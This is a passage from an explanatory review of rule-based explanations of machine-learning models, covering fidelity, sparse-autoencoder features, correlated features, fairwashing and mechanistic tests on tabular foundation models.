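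Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence about non-linear combinations. They limited the rules to one, two or three conditions and measured the AUC on 19 datasets. A rule with two conditions combines two single-feature rules non-linearly, so any improvement might come from an interaction. Single-condition rules did at least as well as rules with up to two conditions on ten datasets. The largest gain from a second condition was on *wilt*, where the AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.89. A third condition brought a significant improvement on only one dataset, *mushrooms*, where the error was already tiny.

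These comparisons suggest that single-feature rules are often enough to predict true labels, as did the risk scores in Moshkovitz and colleagues' experiments. But the comparisons don't show that such rules are enough to describe a model. Lists with different limits contain different rules, so the change in AUC mixes information loss with combination loss. AUC is also measured against true labels, so a small improvement in AUC could accompany a large change in agreement with a particular model.

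## Can rules over a neural network's internal features reproduce what it separates?

So far, the rules have tested measurements that a reader can understand, such as age or blood pressure. Text and images have no such measurements. A reader can learn almost nothing about a photograph from a single pixel, and the effect of a single word depends on the words around it. Researchers who want readable rules therefore often look for features inside the network.

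### Thresholds on internal features

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. These are hard to read directly because one unit (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective. From the activations *h*, an encoder computes feature values *z*, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation *ĥ*. Training minimizes the average of

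‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Ω(*z*),

where the first term measures the error of the approximation, Ω is a penalty that favors few active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Other versions keep the *K* largest feature values and set the rest to zero.

*Position* (2025) defines a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A threshold on such a feature is still a single-feature rule, so the earlier results on cells and votes apply. But these rules also lose information in two new ways, because the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately and a threshold discards how strongly a feature is active.

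Few studies of internal features measure fidelity as defined earlier. Some test whether rules predict when a feature is active. Others test whether features predict a human-assigned label or a real-world event. A good result on either test doesn't show how often the rules would match the network's output.

### Rules for when a feature is active

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Each head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions in the text, with weights that add up to 1. They used sparse autoencoders to split both the input and the output of each head into features. The activation of an output feature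 at position *t* is then approximately

max(0, Σ over *i* of *a*ₜᵢ × Σ over *j* of *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) × value(*j*)),

where *a*ₜᵢ is the share of attention that goes to position *i*, *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the activation of input feature *j* there, and value(*j*) is how strongly that feature promotes the output feature. The attention shares depend on a second score for each pair of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position.

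This formula leads to three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules.** If an earlier feature attracts attention from the current one and has a positive value score, the pair activates the output feature. One first-layer feature is active when "If" appears earlier in the text and the current word is "then".
- **Absence rules.** Some earlier features attract attention but have a negative value score, so they suppress the output feature. Another first-layer feature is active at the "com" of a web address that contains "://", unless "twitter" also appears.
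- **Counting rules.** When several words compete for attention, the result can depend on how often each one occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

A skip-gram rule is a conjunction of two single-feature rules, requiring one feature to be active now and another to have been active earlier. The 24,576 input features form about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current features that direct the most attention to it. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much a small change in each pair's attention score would affect the output feature.

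The description of an output feature is a list of the top-ranked pairs, which serve as rules. It predicts that the feature is active if any rule applies. Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from every attention head, measuring precision and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted). About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The second ranking method reached higher recall with fewer rules but had lower precision.

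Features in later layers needed more rules and were still harder to predict. In the first layer, each input feature can be traced to particular words, so a rule about two features is a rule about two words. In later layers, the input features depend on combinations of earlier words, so describing a rule in words takes longer with each layer. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that the autoencoder's features may be poorly suited to describing attention in those layers.

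A list that predicts activity whenever any of its rules matches cannot express an absence rule such as "unless 'twitter' appears", because adding words to the earlier text can turn a prediction from inactive to active but never the reverse. Friedman and colleagues looked for a suppressing feature for the top-ranked pair of each output feature. They found one for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer and for most features overall. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature, and activations were lower on average in those texts. Inserting a suppressing word at the start of a text lowered the activation, and each extra copy lowered it further.

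This is mostly combination loss, because a weighted vote could give the rule about "twitter" a negative weight, but an "any rule applies" list cannot. Rules that count occurrences involve information loss instead, because a yes-or-no test for "games" gives the same result for one occurrence as for five.

The test was also easier than describing the feature's behavior in ordinary text. The positive examples were the positions where the feature was most active, and the negative examples were random positions where it was inactive. The test excluded weak activations, where overlap is most likely. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the random negatives seldom resemble the positives, so false alarms are rare.

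Testing on equal numbers of positives and negatives also raises the precision. A list of rules that is right on 90% of both the active and the inactive positions has a precision of 90% in this test, but only about 8% in text where the feature is active at 1% of positions.

### Predicting when a robot will fail

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. In a simulator, the robot attempted each of ten household tasks from 50 starting positions, succeeding in 258 of the 500 runs and failing in 242. Rogers and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 64 of them active at once, on activations from the model's first layer.

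To find features associated with success or failure, they averaged each feature over a moving window of 40 time steps, ranked the runs by that feature's highest average, and examined the top 30 for each feature. Among the top 30 runs for feature 480, 29 failed, and among those for feature 1578, 28 succeeded.

These features look like excellent single-feature rules only at their highest activations. Feature 480 was active in 303 runs. Only 242 runs failed, so at least 61 of the 303 must have succeeded, and the rule "if feature 480 is active, the robot will fail" has a precision of at most 80%. A threshold high enough to select only the top 30 runs raises the precision to 97%, but the rule then catches only 29 of the 242 failures.

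Some of the association with failure may also come from the tasks. For three of the four features most strongly linked to failure, all of the top 30 runs came from a single task. Rogers and colleagues' examples for these features all come from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, which succeeded only 12% of the time. A feature that merely detected this task would therefore seem to predict failure. If its top 30 runs were a random selection of the task's 50, at least 29 would be failures about 3% of the time, which is not surprising for the most extreme of 2,048 features. Feature 480 is harder to explain this way, because its top 30 runs came from four tasks.

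Combining the features worked much better than relying on any one of them. At each time step, Rogers and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all 2,048 feature averages to predict whether the run would fail. On 95 held-out runs, the AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the same method on the raw activations. A linear combination of the sparse features therefore separated failing runs from the others essentially as well as a linear combination of the raw activations. The regression used the strength of each feature, so this result doesn't show that a vote of yes-or-no rules would do as well.

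An AUC of 0.81 is also less impressive than it seems, because elapsed time alone helps predict the outcome. Successful runs end early, so most of the late time steps belong to failures. The task also helps predict the outcome. Ranking the 500 runs only by their task's overall success rate gives an AUC of 0.70, while the regression on sparse features had an AUC of 0.68 during the first 80 steps. A fairer test compared failures with successes at matching times, using only the part of each failed run from which the robot could still recover. The AUC was 0.71 for the sparse features and 0.65 for the raw activations, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

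These results also don't show that the robot's controller uses the features. A logistic regression can predict failure from anything in the activations that correlates with it, including which task the camera shows, whether or not that affects the next movement. Rogers and colleagues describe the features as markers of success or failure, not as causes. The regression also has 2,048 weights at each time step, too many for a readable explanation.

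### Probing with only a few features

A readable summary would need far fewer features. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations, and sparse probing limits it to a few features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested sparse probing on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 sparse features whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

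These probes generally did worse than a logistic regression on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding the sparse probes to five standard methods helped when they chose the method for each task using separate validation data. They chose the sparse probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average AUC on test data. The sparse probes brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled.

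Part of this gap may come from choosing features by their individual scores rather than as a set, but the features also lose information. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so researchers can check whether an autoencoder recovers them. The best autoencoder detected the known features with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the activations for each feature.

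Some of that loss may be avoidable. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that probes on sparse features can match probes on raw activations but never exceed them. It also tests a slower method that searches for the best sparse description of each input instead of relying on a trained encoder. This method beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six.

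Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, using a weighted vote of single-feature rules. They added up each feature's activations over all the words of a text, recorded whether the total exceeded 1, and fitted a logistic regression to these yes-or-no values. The F1 score was above 0.8 on tasks such as detecting toxic messages and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The vote did better than a probe on the raw activations, so thresholds need not destroy much useful information. However, it used every feature in the autoencoder, which meant about 16,000 to 131,000 rules, far too many to read.

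The comparison also favored the vote, because its features covered the whole text while the raw-activation probe used only the activations at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave sparse probes information from every word, the share of datasets on which the probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use every word. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this advantage may not fully explain why the two studies disagree, since they also differ in their data, features and classifiers.

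In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran the same 113 tasks on eight language models using only one feature per task. They compared ordinary neurons with the features of transcoders, networks similar to sparse autoencoders that learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input. The average AUC was 0.76 to 0.85 for transcoder features and 0.81 to 0.86 for neurons. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best layer for each task using the test results. Even so, the classes overlap considerably on the best single feature for a typical task.

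All of these probes predict labels, not the network's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a simplified network more directly, by comparing its next-word predictions with the original's. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to the layer's output. The resulting predictions were closer to the original's than those of a network built from transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. Reproducing a network's layer outputs more accurately therefore does not reliably bring a simplified version closer to its predictions.

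### Does a feature mean what its label says?

A rule about an internal feature is only as readable as the description of that feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether single features could detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. But in ordinary text, the passage that activated a selected neuron most strongly almost never contained the word pair, while for transcoder features the top passage contained it 76% of the time. The neurons could still score well because the test contained only the word pair and phrases with just one of its two words. A neuron that responds mainly to something else can be slightly more active for "social security" than for "social" followed by another word.

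Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems with sparse features. One feature distinguished AI-written text from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a period. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, so "mentions a living room" was too broad a description of it.

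*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature pure if only the described concept activates it strongly. One feature in the study activated on the word "each", but also on many unrelated words. Many descriptions of neurons in a Llama model scored well on a standard test of how well descriptions predict activations, even though the neurons had low purity. A rule that uses such a feature may match the network's output but mislead a reader about which inputs it covers.

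The features also depend partly on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, only 9,800 had a close match in another training run. Two researchers could therefore describe the same network with largely different features.

### Rules for learned features in tables and medical images

For tabular data, one can describe an internal feature by a rule about the original measurements. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTab*, do this in four steps:

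1. Train an ordinary neural network and fit a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer.
2. Retrain the network's final layer to predict the class from the autoencoder's reconstruction.
3. Merge the decoder with the final layer, so that the class scores are a linear combination of the sparse features.
4. For each feature, find the training cases that activate it most strongly, and learn a short rule that covers as many of them as possible.

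The table compares the original network with the version that uses sparse features. The F1 scores measure agreement with the true labels, and the last column gives the average number of features active in a decision.

| Dataset | F1 score of the original network | F1 score with sparse features | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 0.796 | 0.795 | 29 |
| churn (bank customers) | 0.751 | 0.752 | 33 |
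| credit | 0.693 | 0.700 | 19 |
| spambase | 0.945 | 0.948 | 3 |
| covertype (forests) | 0.870 | 0.878 | 115 |
| gesture | 0.632 | 0.634 | 32 |
| car | 0.955 | 0.955 | 27 |

Replacing the last hidden layer with sparse features barely reduced accuracy. But the predictions use the features' activations, not their rules, so the accuracy doesn't measure how well the rules would classify by themselves. On *spambase*, which needs the fewest features per decision, each rule applies to only 31% to 56% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. One could measure how much is lost by using the rules alone by replacing each activation with a 1 if its rule applies and a 0 if it doesn't, refitting the weights and calculating the fidelity to the network.

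Some of the rules are also redundant. In the full list for *adult* in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), nine features have the same rule, "capital gain above 70,654.5", which covers 152 people. A reader can't tell these features apart by their rules, so only the sum of their nine weights is meaningful. Elhadri and colleagues plan to remove such duplicates.

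*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) extracts rules from the internal features of networks that process endoscopy images. The method divides each image into 196 patches and compares the network's activations for each patch with typical examples of normal and abnormal tissue. It labels each similarity as low, medium or high, which amounts to setting thresholds on one feature. A patch counts as abnormal if the evidence from the abnormal examples outweighs that from the normal ones, and the image counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do.

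With a network pretrained on endoscopy images, this produced 35 rules with at most six conditions each for one collection of capsule-endoscopy images. Readers can see example tissue for each condition. The rules had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the same activations. On a second collection, both reached 0.99. With a network pretrained on everyday photographs, the rules fell further behind the probe, at 0.78 against 0.84 on the first collection and 0.94 against 0.97 on the second.

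Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that the 35 rules reproduce their classifier's decisions exactly, but they built that classifier from the same similarities as the rules. The linear probe is a different classifier, and the small gap in AUC does not show how often the rules would disagree with it on individual images.

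## Does matching the outputs show that the rules are the model's reasons?

A set of rules can match a model's outputs on every case in a population and still test features that the model doesn't use. This happens when features are correlated, because a rule about one feature can then give the same results as a rule about another.

### Two features with the same information

Suppose a hospital's model predicts high risk for every patient diagnosed with hypertension and low risk for everyone else, using no other information. Of the 1,000 patients in its records, 400 have the diagnosis and take blood-pressure pills, and the other 600 have no diagnosis and take no pills. The rules "if diagnosed, high risk, otherwise low risk" and "if on pills, high risk, otherwise low risk" both have 100% fidelity, but only the diagnosis rule describes how the model makes its predictions.

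More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two rules, and neither can fitting a weighted vote. If the diagnosis has weight *a* and the pills have weight *b*, a patient with both scores *a* + *b* and a patient with neither scores zero. Any pair of weights with the same sum makes the same predictions, even if the pills have all the weight.

To tell the rules apart, we need cases where the features disagree. Suppose ten diagnosed patients don't take pills and ten undiagnosed patients take them for another reason. The pills rule is now wrong for 20 patients in 1,000, so its fidelity is 98%. A test on 100 patients from this population would still include no such patients about 13% of the time.

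Anyone who can run the model on altered records can break the correlation by shuffling the pills entries among the patients. The model's predictions stay the same, but the pills rule now agrees with them only by chance, on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of cases.

| Records | Fidelity of the diagnosis rule | Fidelity of the pills rule |
|---|---|---|
| Features always agree | 100% | 100% |
| Features disagree for 20 patients in 1,000 | 100% | 98% |
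| Pills entries shuffled | 100% | 52% |

The 52% is evidence that the model doesn't depend on the pills. It isn't an estimate of how well the pills rule would do in practice, because shuffling can produce records that no real patient would have.

The difference matters when people act on the explanation. A patient who read the pills rule might stop taking the pills to get a lower risk score. The score would stay the same, and the patient's blood pressure might rise. Similarly, the internal features that predicted a robot's failures may only be correlated with the causes of those failures.

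*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses the same kind of example to prove that a summary with perfect fidelity can mislead. The model tests a feature that users would want it to ignore, such as race, while the summary tests an acceptable feature that always has the same value as the first.

They also prove that the correlation need not be perfect. Their bound depends on three quantities:

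- δ is the share of cases on which the best unrestricted summary disagrees with the model.
- ε₁ is the share on which the model disagrees with the closest classifier that avoids the prohibited features. This classifier can be as complex as necessary.
- ε₂ is the extra disagreement that results from also banning those features from a summary of that second classifier.

Some summary without the prohibited features then disagrees with the model on at most δ + 2ε₁ + ε₂ of cases. If δ is 1%, ε₁ is 2% and ε₂ is 1%, its fidelity is at least 94%. The proof uses the fact that two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them disagrees with a third. It passes through the second classifier twice, so ε₁ counts twice.

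### Agreement that fails on new inputs

A summary that relies on a correlation stops matching the model when the correlation changes. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure when they simplified parts of a network instead of writing rules about it.

They trained small language models on sequences of brackets, such as "([])", in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models predicted closing brackets perfectly for familiar arrangements and almost perfectly for new ones. On sequences with deeper nesting, they were right about 75% of the time.

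To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It compares lists of numbers that represent the positions in the sequence. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to the few dimensions along which they varied most. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. The simplified lists seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the original needed for unfamiliar cases.

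Another simplification put all of the model's attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. This version matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it erred in the opposite direction by being slightly more accurate. Someone who studied only the simplified models could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the original would handle new cases.

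The researchers repeated the first simplification on larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified and original models agreed less often on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such characters to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. Agreement showed no clear drop on Java code with deeper nesting, so not every kind of new input reduces it.

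Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They also suggest that basing the simplification on more varied data might shrink some of the gaps.

Later experiments on tabular data also show that how well a surrogate matches a model depends on the population. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The *R*² between the surrogate and the network was about 0.65 in that range. It was nearly the same for the top 10% of incomes but fell to 0.29 for the bottom 10%.

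In the top 10%, the surrogate agreed with the network as well as it did in the middle range, but the network's typical error in predicting prices had risen from 0.52 to 0.93, which made it less accurate than the surrogate. Stable fidelity therefore doesn't show that either model still predicts the true outcome well.

### Losing what made the network useful

Even on familiar inputs, a surrogate can match most of a network's output and miss the part that made the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh's clearest example uses medical insurance costs:

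| Comparison | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Network and true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate and the network | 0.92 |
| Linear surrogate and true costs | 0.67 |

An *R*² of 0.92 leaves 0.08 unexplained, which is almost as large as the network's 0.09 advantage over the linear model. If the surrogate's departures from the network were unrelated to the network's own errors, the surrogate's *R*² for true costs would be roughly 0.87 − 0.08 = 0.79, about the same as for the linear model fitted directly to the data. The actual figure was lower, so the two kinds of error must have tended to be in the same direction.

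This surrogate was a straight-line formula for a numerical prediction, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a set of rules would lose. But the same comparison is useful for any rule summary. A fidelity of 95% is less impressive if the model is only three percentage points more accurate than a simple classifier, because the 5% of cases where the rules and the model disagree could include all of the model's improvement.

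### Summaries designed to mislead

The owner of a model can exploit the freedom to choose among summaries with similar fidelity. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for creating the false impression that a model respects an ethical value. Their program searches for short rule lists that match an unfair model but look fair. It looks for low values of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

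where β sets the importance of appearing fair and λ penalizes long lists. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favorable prediction.

The program imitated random forests on two datasets. For each dataset, Aïvodji and colleagues generated many candidate lists, kept those less than half as unfair as the model, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

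| Data | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Fidelity of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica (reoffending, by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A separate auditing tool ranked the features by their influence on each classifier's output. Gender ranked second for the income model but last for its rule list. On the reoffending data, race ranked fifth for the model and thirteenth for the rule list.

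The income result is more worrying, because a list that disagrees with the model on a quarter of cases is not a convincing description. But even much higher fidelity would not rule out fairwashing. Within a group, the surrogate's rate of favorable predictions can differ from the model's by at most the share of that group on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of all people and the smaller group makes up a share *p*, the difference between the groups' rates can therefore change by up to *d*/*p*. When the smaller group is a third of the population, disagreement on 4.3% of people is enough to hide a 13-percentage-point gap completely. An auditor should therefore compare the surrogate's rates with the model's in each group rather than rely on overall fidelity.

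Explanations of single decisions are even easier to manipulate. For each of 2,634 women who had received an unfavorable prediction, the program found a rule list that gave her the same prediction and had zero unfairness among similar people. These two conditions are easy to meet, since a rule that rejects everybody meets both.

Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the group used to build the list. This is a weak warning sign, because an honest summary can also do slightly worse on new people.

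Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such summaries affect trust. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use past jail time and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted, and produced three rule summaries of it.

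In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of the summaries. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
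| Summary 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but a difference as large as 9% versus 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Their written reasons confirmed that they mainly looked for race and gender.

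Leaving out race doesn't make the decisions much fairer. Summary 3 disagrees with the classifier on only 1.8% of defendants. If two racial groups were equally large, the gap between their rates of "risky" predictions under the summary would be within 3.6 percentage points of the gap under the classifier. So the summary must reproduce almost any large racial gap through other features. The students could have detected such a gap by comparing the groups' predictions, but not by reading the list of features.

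Interactive explanations may reduce the risk. When six other students could ask for different summaries, such as one showing how the classifier treats defendants of different races, only one of them trusted the model. But a dishonest owner would have no reason to let people ask for other summaries.

### When agreement is the right test

Some users only need to predict what a model will do, and fidelity on the relevant population directly measures how well a rule does this. A hospital might want to estimate how many patients the model will flag next month, or a doctor might want to anticipate its answer for a typical patient. The pills rule works perfectly for both purposes as long as the features continue to agree.

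Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) designed MUSE for this use in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. The method divides the population into groups and lists separate rules for each. A doctor can choose the features that define the groups, for example to see how a depression model labels patients with different exercise and smoking habits. MUSE measures fidelity by counting disagreements between the rules and the model's labels. In user studies, people could work out the model's behavior quickly and accurately from the summaries.

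Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted this method to produce their misleading summaries. The difference is in what people infer from the rules. Summary 3 predicts well which defendants the classifier calls risky, but it misleads people about whether the classifier uses race.

For prediction, the main danger is a change in the population. If the surrogate disagrees with the model on a share *d* of the original population, and no kind of case becomes more than *c* times as common, then they disagree on at most *c* × *d* of the new population. For example, if the pills rule has a fidelity of 98% and patients whose diagnosis and pills don't match become five times as common, its fidelity falls to 90%. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of cases that never occurred before, which included many of Friedman and colleagues' new bracket sequences.

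### Explain the model or replace it?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made a more general objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If an explanation matches the model perfectly, we could discard the model and use the explanation to make the decisions. If it doesn't, it is wrong for some people, and users cannot fully trust either the explanation or the model. Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly, and disputes the common belief that they must be less accurate.

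Correlated features strengthen this argument. A summary that matches all the model's predictions for current patients may still treat future patients differently from the model, so it is not really the same classifier. But if a hospital used the pills rule directly, staff would at least know what determined each prediction.

The usual reply to Rudin's recommendation is that complex models are more accurate, as Lakkaraju and Bastani say of neural networks and random forests. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' experiments, short scores nearly matched the best alternative on most datasets but fell far behind on a few. Following the recommendation therefore loses little accuracy on some problems and may lose a lot on others. Fitting an understandable model and comparing its accuracy with the complex model's shows how much is lost on a given problem.

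Some people also can't replace the model. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it. A regulator or a rejected applicant has to investigate the model that made the decision, and a replacement wouldn't show why the original model made it.

Rudin's argument is also weaker when a summary identifies the cases it cannot explain. The summary that defers near the diagonal is an incomplete description of the sum model, but it never gives a false prediction.

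### Changing the inputs

One can test directly whether a model depends on a feature by changing that feature, holding everything else constant and seeing whether the output changes. This needs no access to the model's internals. For a rule with a threshold, one can move each case from just below the threshold to just above it. If the model's score never changes, the model doesn't use that threshold for those cases, however high the rule's fidelity.

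Tan and colleagues ran this kind of check by varying the time since a person last opened an account and watching the network's score. Liu and Yang's auditor could also run one, because it was free to invent patients.

Changing one feature at a time can miss a dependence on several features. In the four-risk-factor model, a patient who is old, has high blood pressure, smokes and has diabetes is high risk for two separate reasons. Removing any one factor leaves the prediction unchanged, although the model uses all four.

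Testing every possible input shows only how the output depends on the inputs, so it cannot distinguish the clinic's scoring formula from a stored table of the same answers. Researchers have to examine or alter the software itself to tell which one it uses.

### Testing rules inside a network

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* is the most detailed recent attempt to do this for classifiers of tabular data. It studies three networks, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. Each takes a table of labeled cases and a new case, and predicts the new case's label without further training.

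The researchers propose a weighted vote to describe TabPFNv2. In its layer 9, the network gives each labeled case an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The rule adds up the weights for each class:

P(class *k*) = Σ over labeled cases *i* in class *k* of *a*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the weight of case *i*, averaged over six parallel sets of weights. If three cases have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the labels high, low and high, the vote gives high risk a probability of 70%. The same kind of vote describes Mitra. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representations of the labeled cases in each class, then assigns the new case to the class with the nearest average.

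These rules take the network's internal numbers as inputs, so they are not single-feature rules and nobody could apply them without the network. A formula for the similarity between cases, fitted to the preceding layer, typically explained only about 60% of the variation in TabPFNv2's attention weights. The study is still useful here because it tests its rules against four explicit conditions. The rule's probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or higher, Cohen's kappa for the predicted classes must be at least 0.8, and the rule's accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's. The match must also hold after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network the rule refers to.

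The study reports these results:

| Model and task | Rule | Probabilities | Accuracy | Predicted classes | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, two to eight classes | vote | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | vote | fail | borderline | borderline | pass |
| TabPFNv2, numerical predictions | vote | pass | pass | not applicable | pass |
| TabICLv2, classes | nearest average | pass | pass | pass | pass |
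| TabICLv2, numerical predictions | nearest average | fail | fail | not applicable | pass |
| Mitra, classes | vote | pass | borderline | pass | pass |

Some of these verdicts are generous. Mitra's vote is 4.5 points less accurate than Mitra itself, which exceeds the limit. TabPFNv2's vote is 5.0 points less accurate than the network across all 49 datasets, so it meets the accuracy condition only when the ten-class tasks are left out. The researchers also report that the rules meet the joint criterion on 40 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2, but those counts use only the first two conditions.

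The evidence for the intervention condition is also weaker than the definition requires. In the main experiment on TabPFNv2, the researchers removed the part that the rule refers to instead of preserving only that part. They replaced the attention weights in layer 9 with equal weights, and accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. This shows that the network needs those weights, but not that they are enough to produce its predictions. The researchers acknowledge that later processing may contribute when there are many classes.

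The evidence listed for TabICLv2 is that the vote fails on its internal representations, with 47% accuracy, while the nearest-average rule reaches 85%. On TabPFNv2, the vote reaches 80% and the nearest-average rule only 52%. These comparisons show that the two networks organize information differently, but they don't alter how either network works.

The two networks nevertheless give very similar answers. This makes the study a good demonstration of why agreement in outputs is weak evidence about reasons:

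| Comparison | Share of cases with the same predicted class |
|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 | 93.4% |
| TabPFNv2 and its own vote | 87.4% |
| TabICLv2 and its own nearest-average rule | 92.2% |
| TabICLv2 and the vote taken from TabPFNv2 | 86.2% |

If fidelity were the only test, TabICLv2 would be a better description of TabPFNv2 than the vote is. The vote also matches TabICLv2 almost as well as it matches TabPFNv2, the network it came from.

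The researchers then used the rules to predict what would make the networks fail. If TabPFNv2 relies on a vote among similar cases, changing the labels of the most central cases should lower its accuracy. Replacing every value with its rank in the column should do the same to TabICLv2 if it relies on distances to class averages, because ranks discard the original distances. Both changes reduced accuracy, and they hurt these two networks more than an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered data.

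However, each attack hurt both networks by similar amounts. TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points and TabICLv2 lost 3.3 when the labels were changed, and they lost 8.0 and 10.1 points when ranks replaced the values. The attacks therefore support the broad idea that both networks compare new cases with labeled ones, but they don't show which network uses a vote and which uses class averages. Mitra lost only 0.4 points when ranks replaced the values, although its rule is also a vote. The researchers attribute this to a preliminary step in which Mitra converts values to quantiles, which the voting rule doesn't include.

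The researchers write that their rules "are not claims about internal computation". They present the rules as simple descriptions that reproduce each model's behavior and lead to predictions that experiments can refute.
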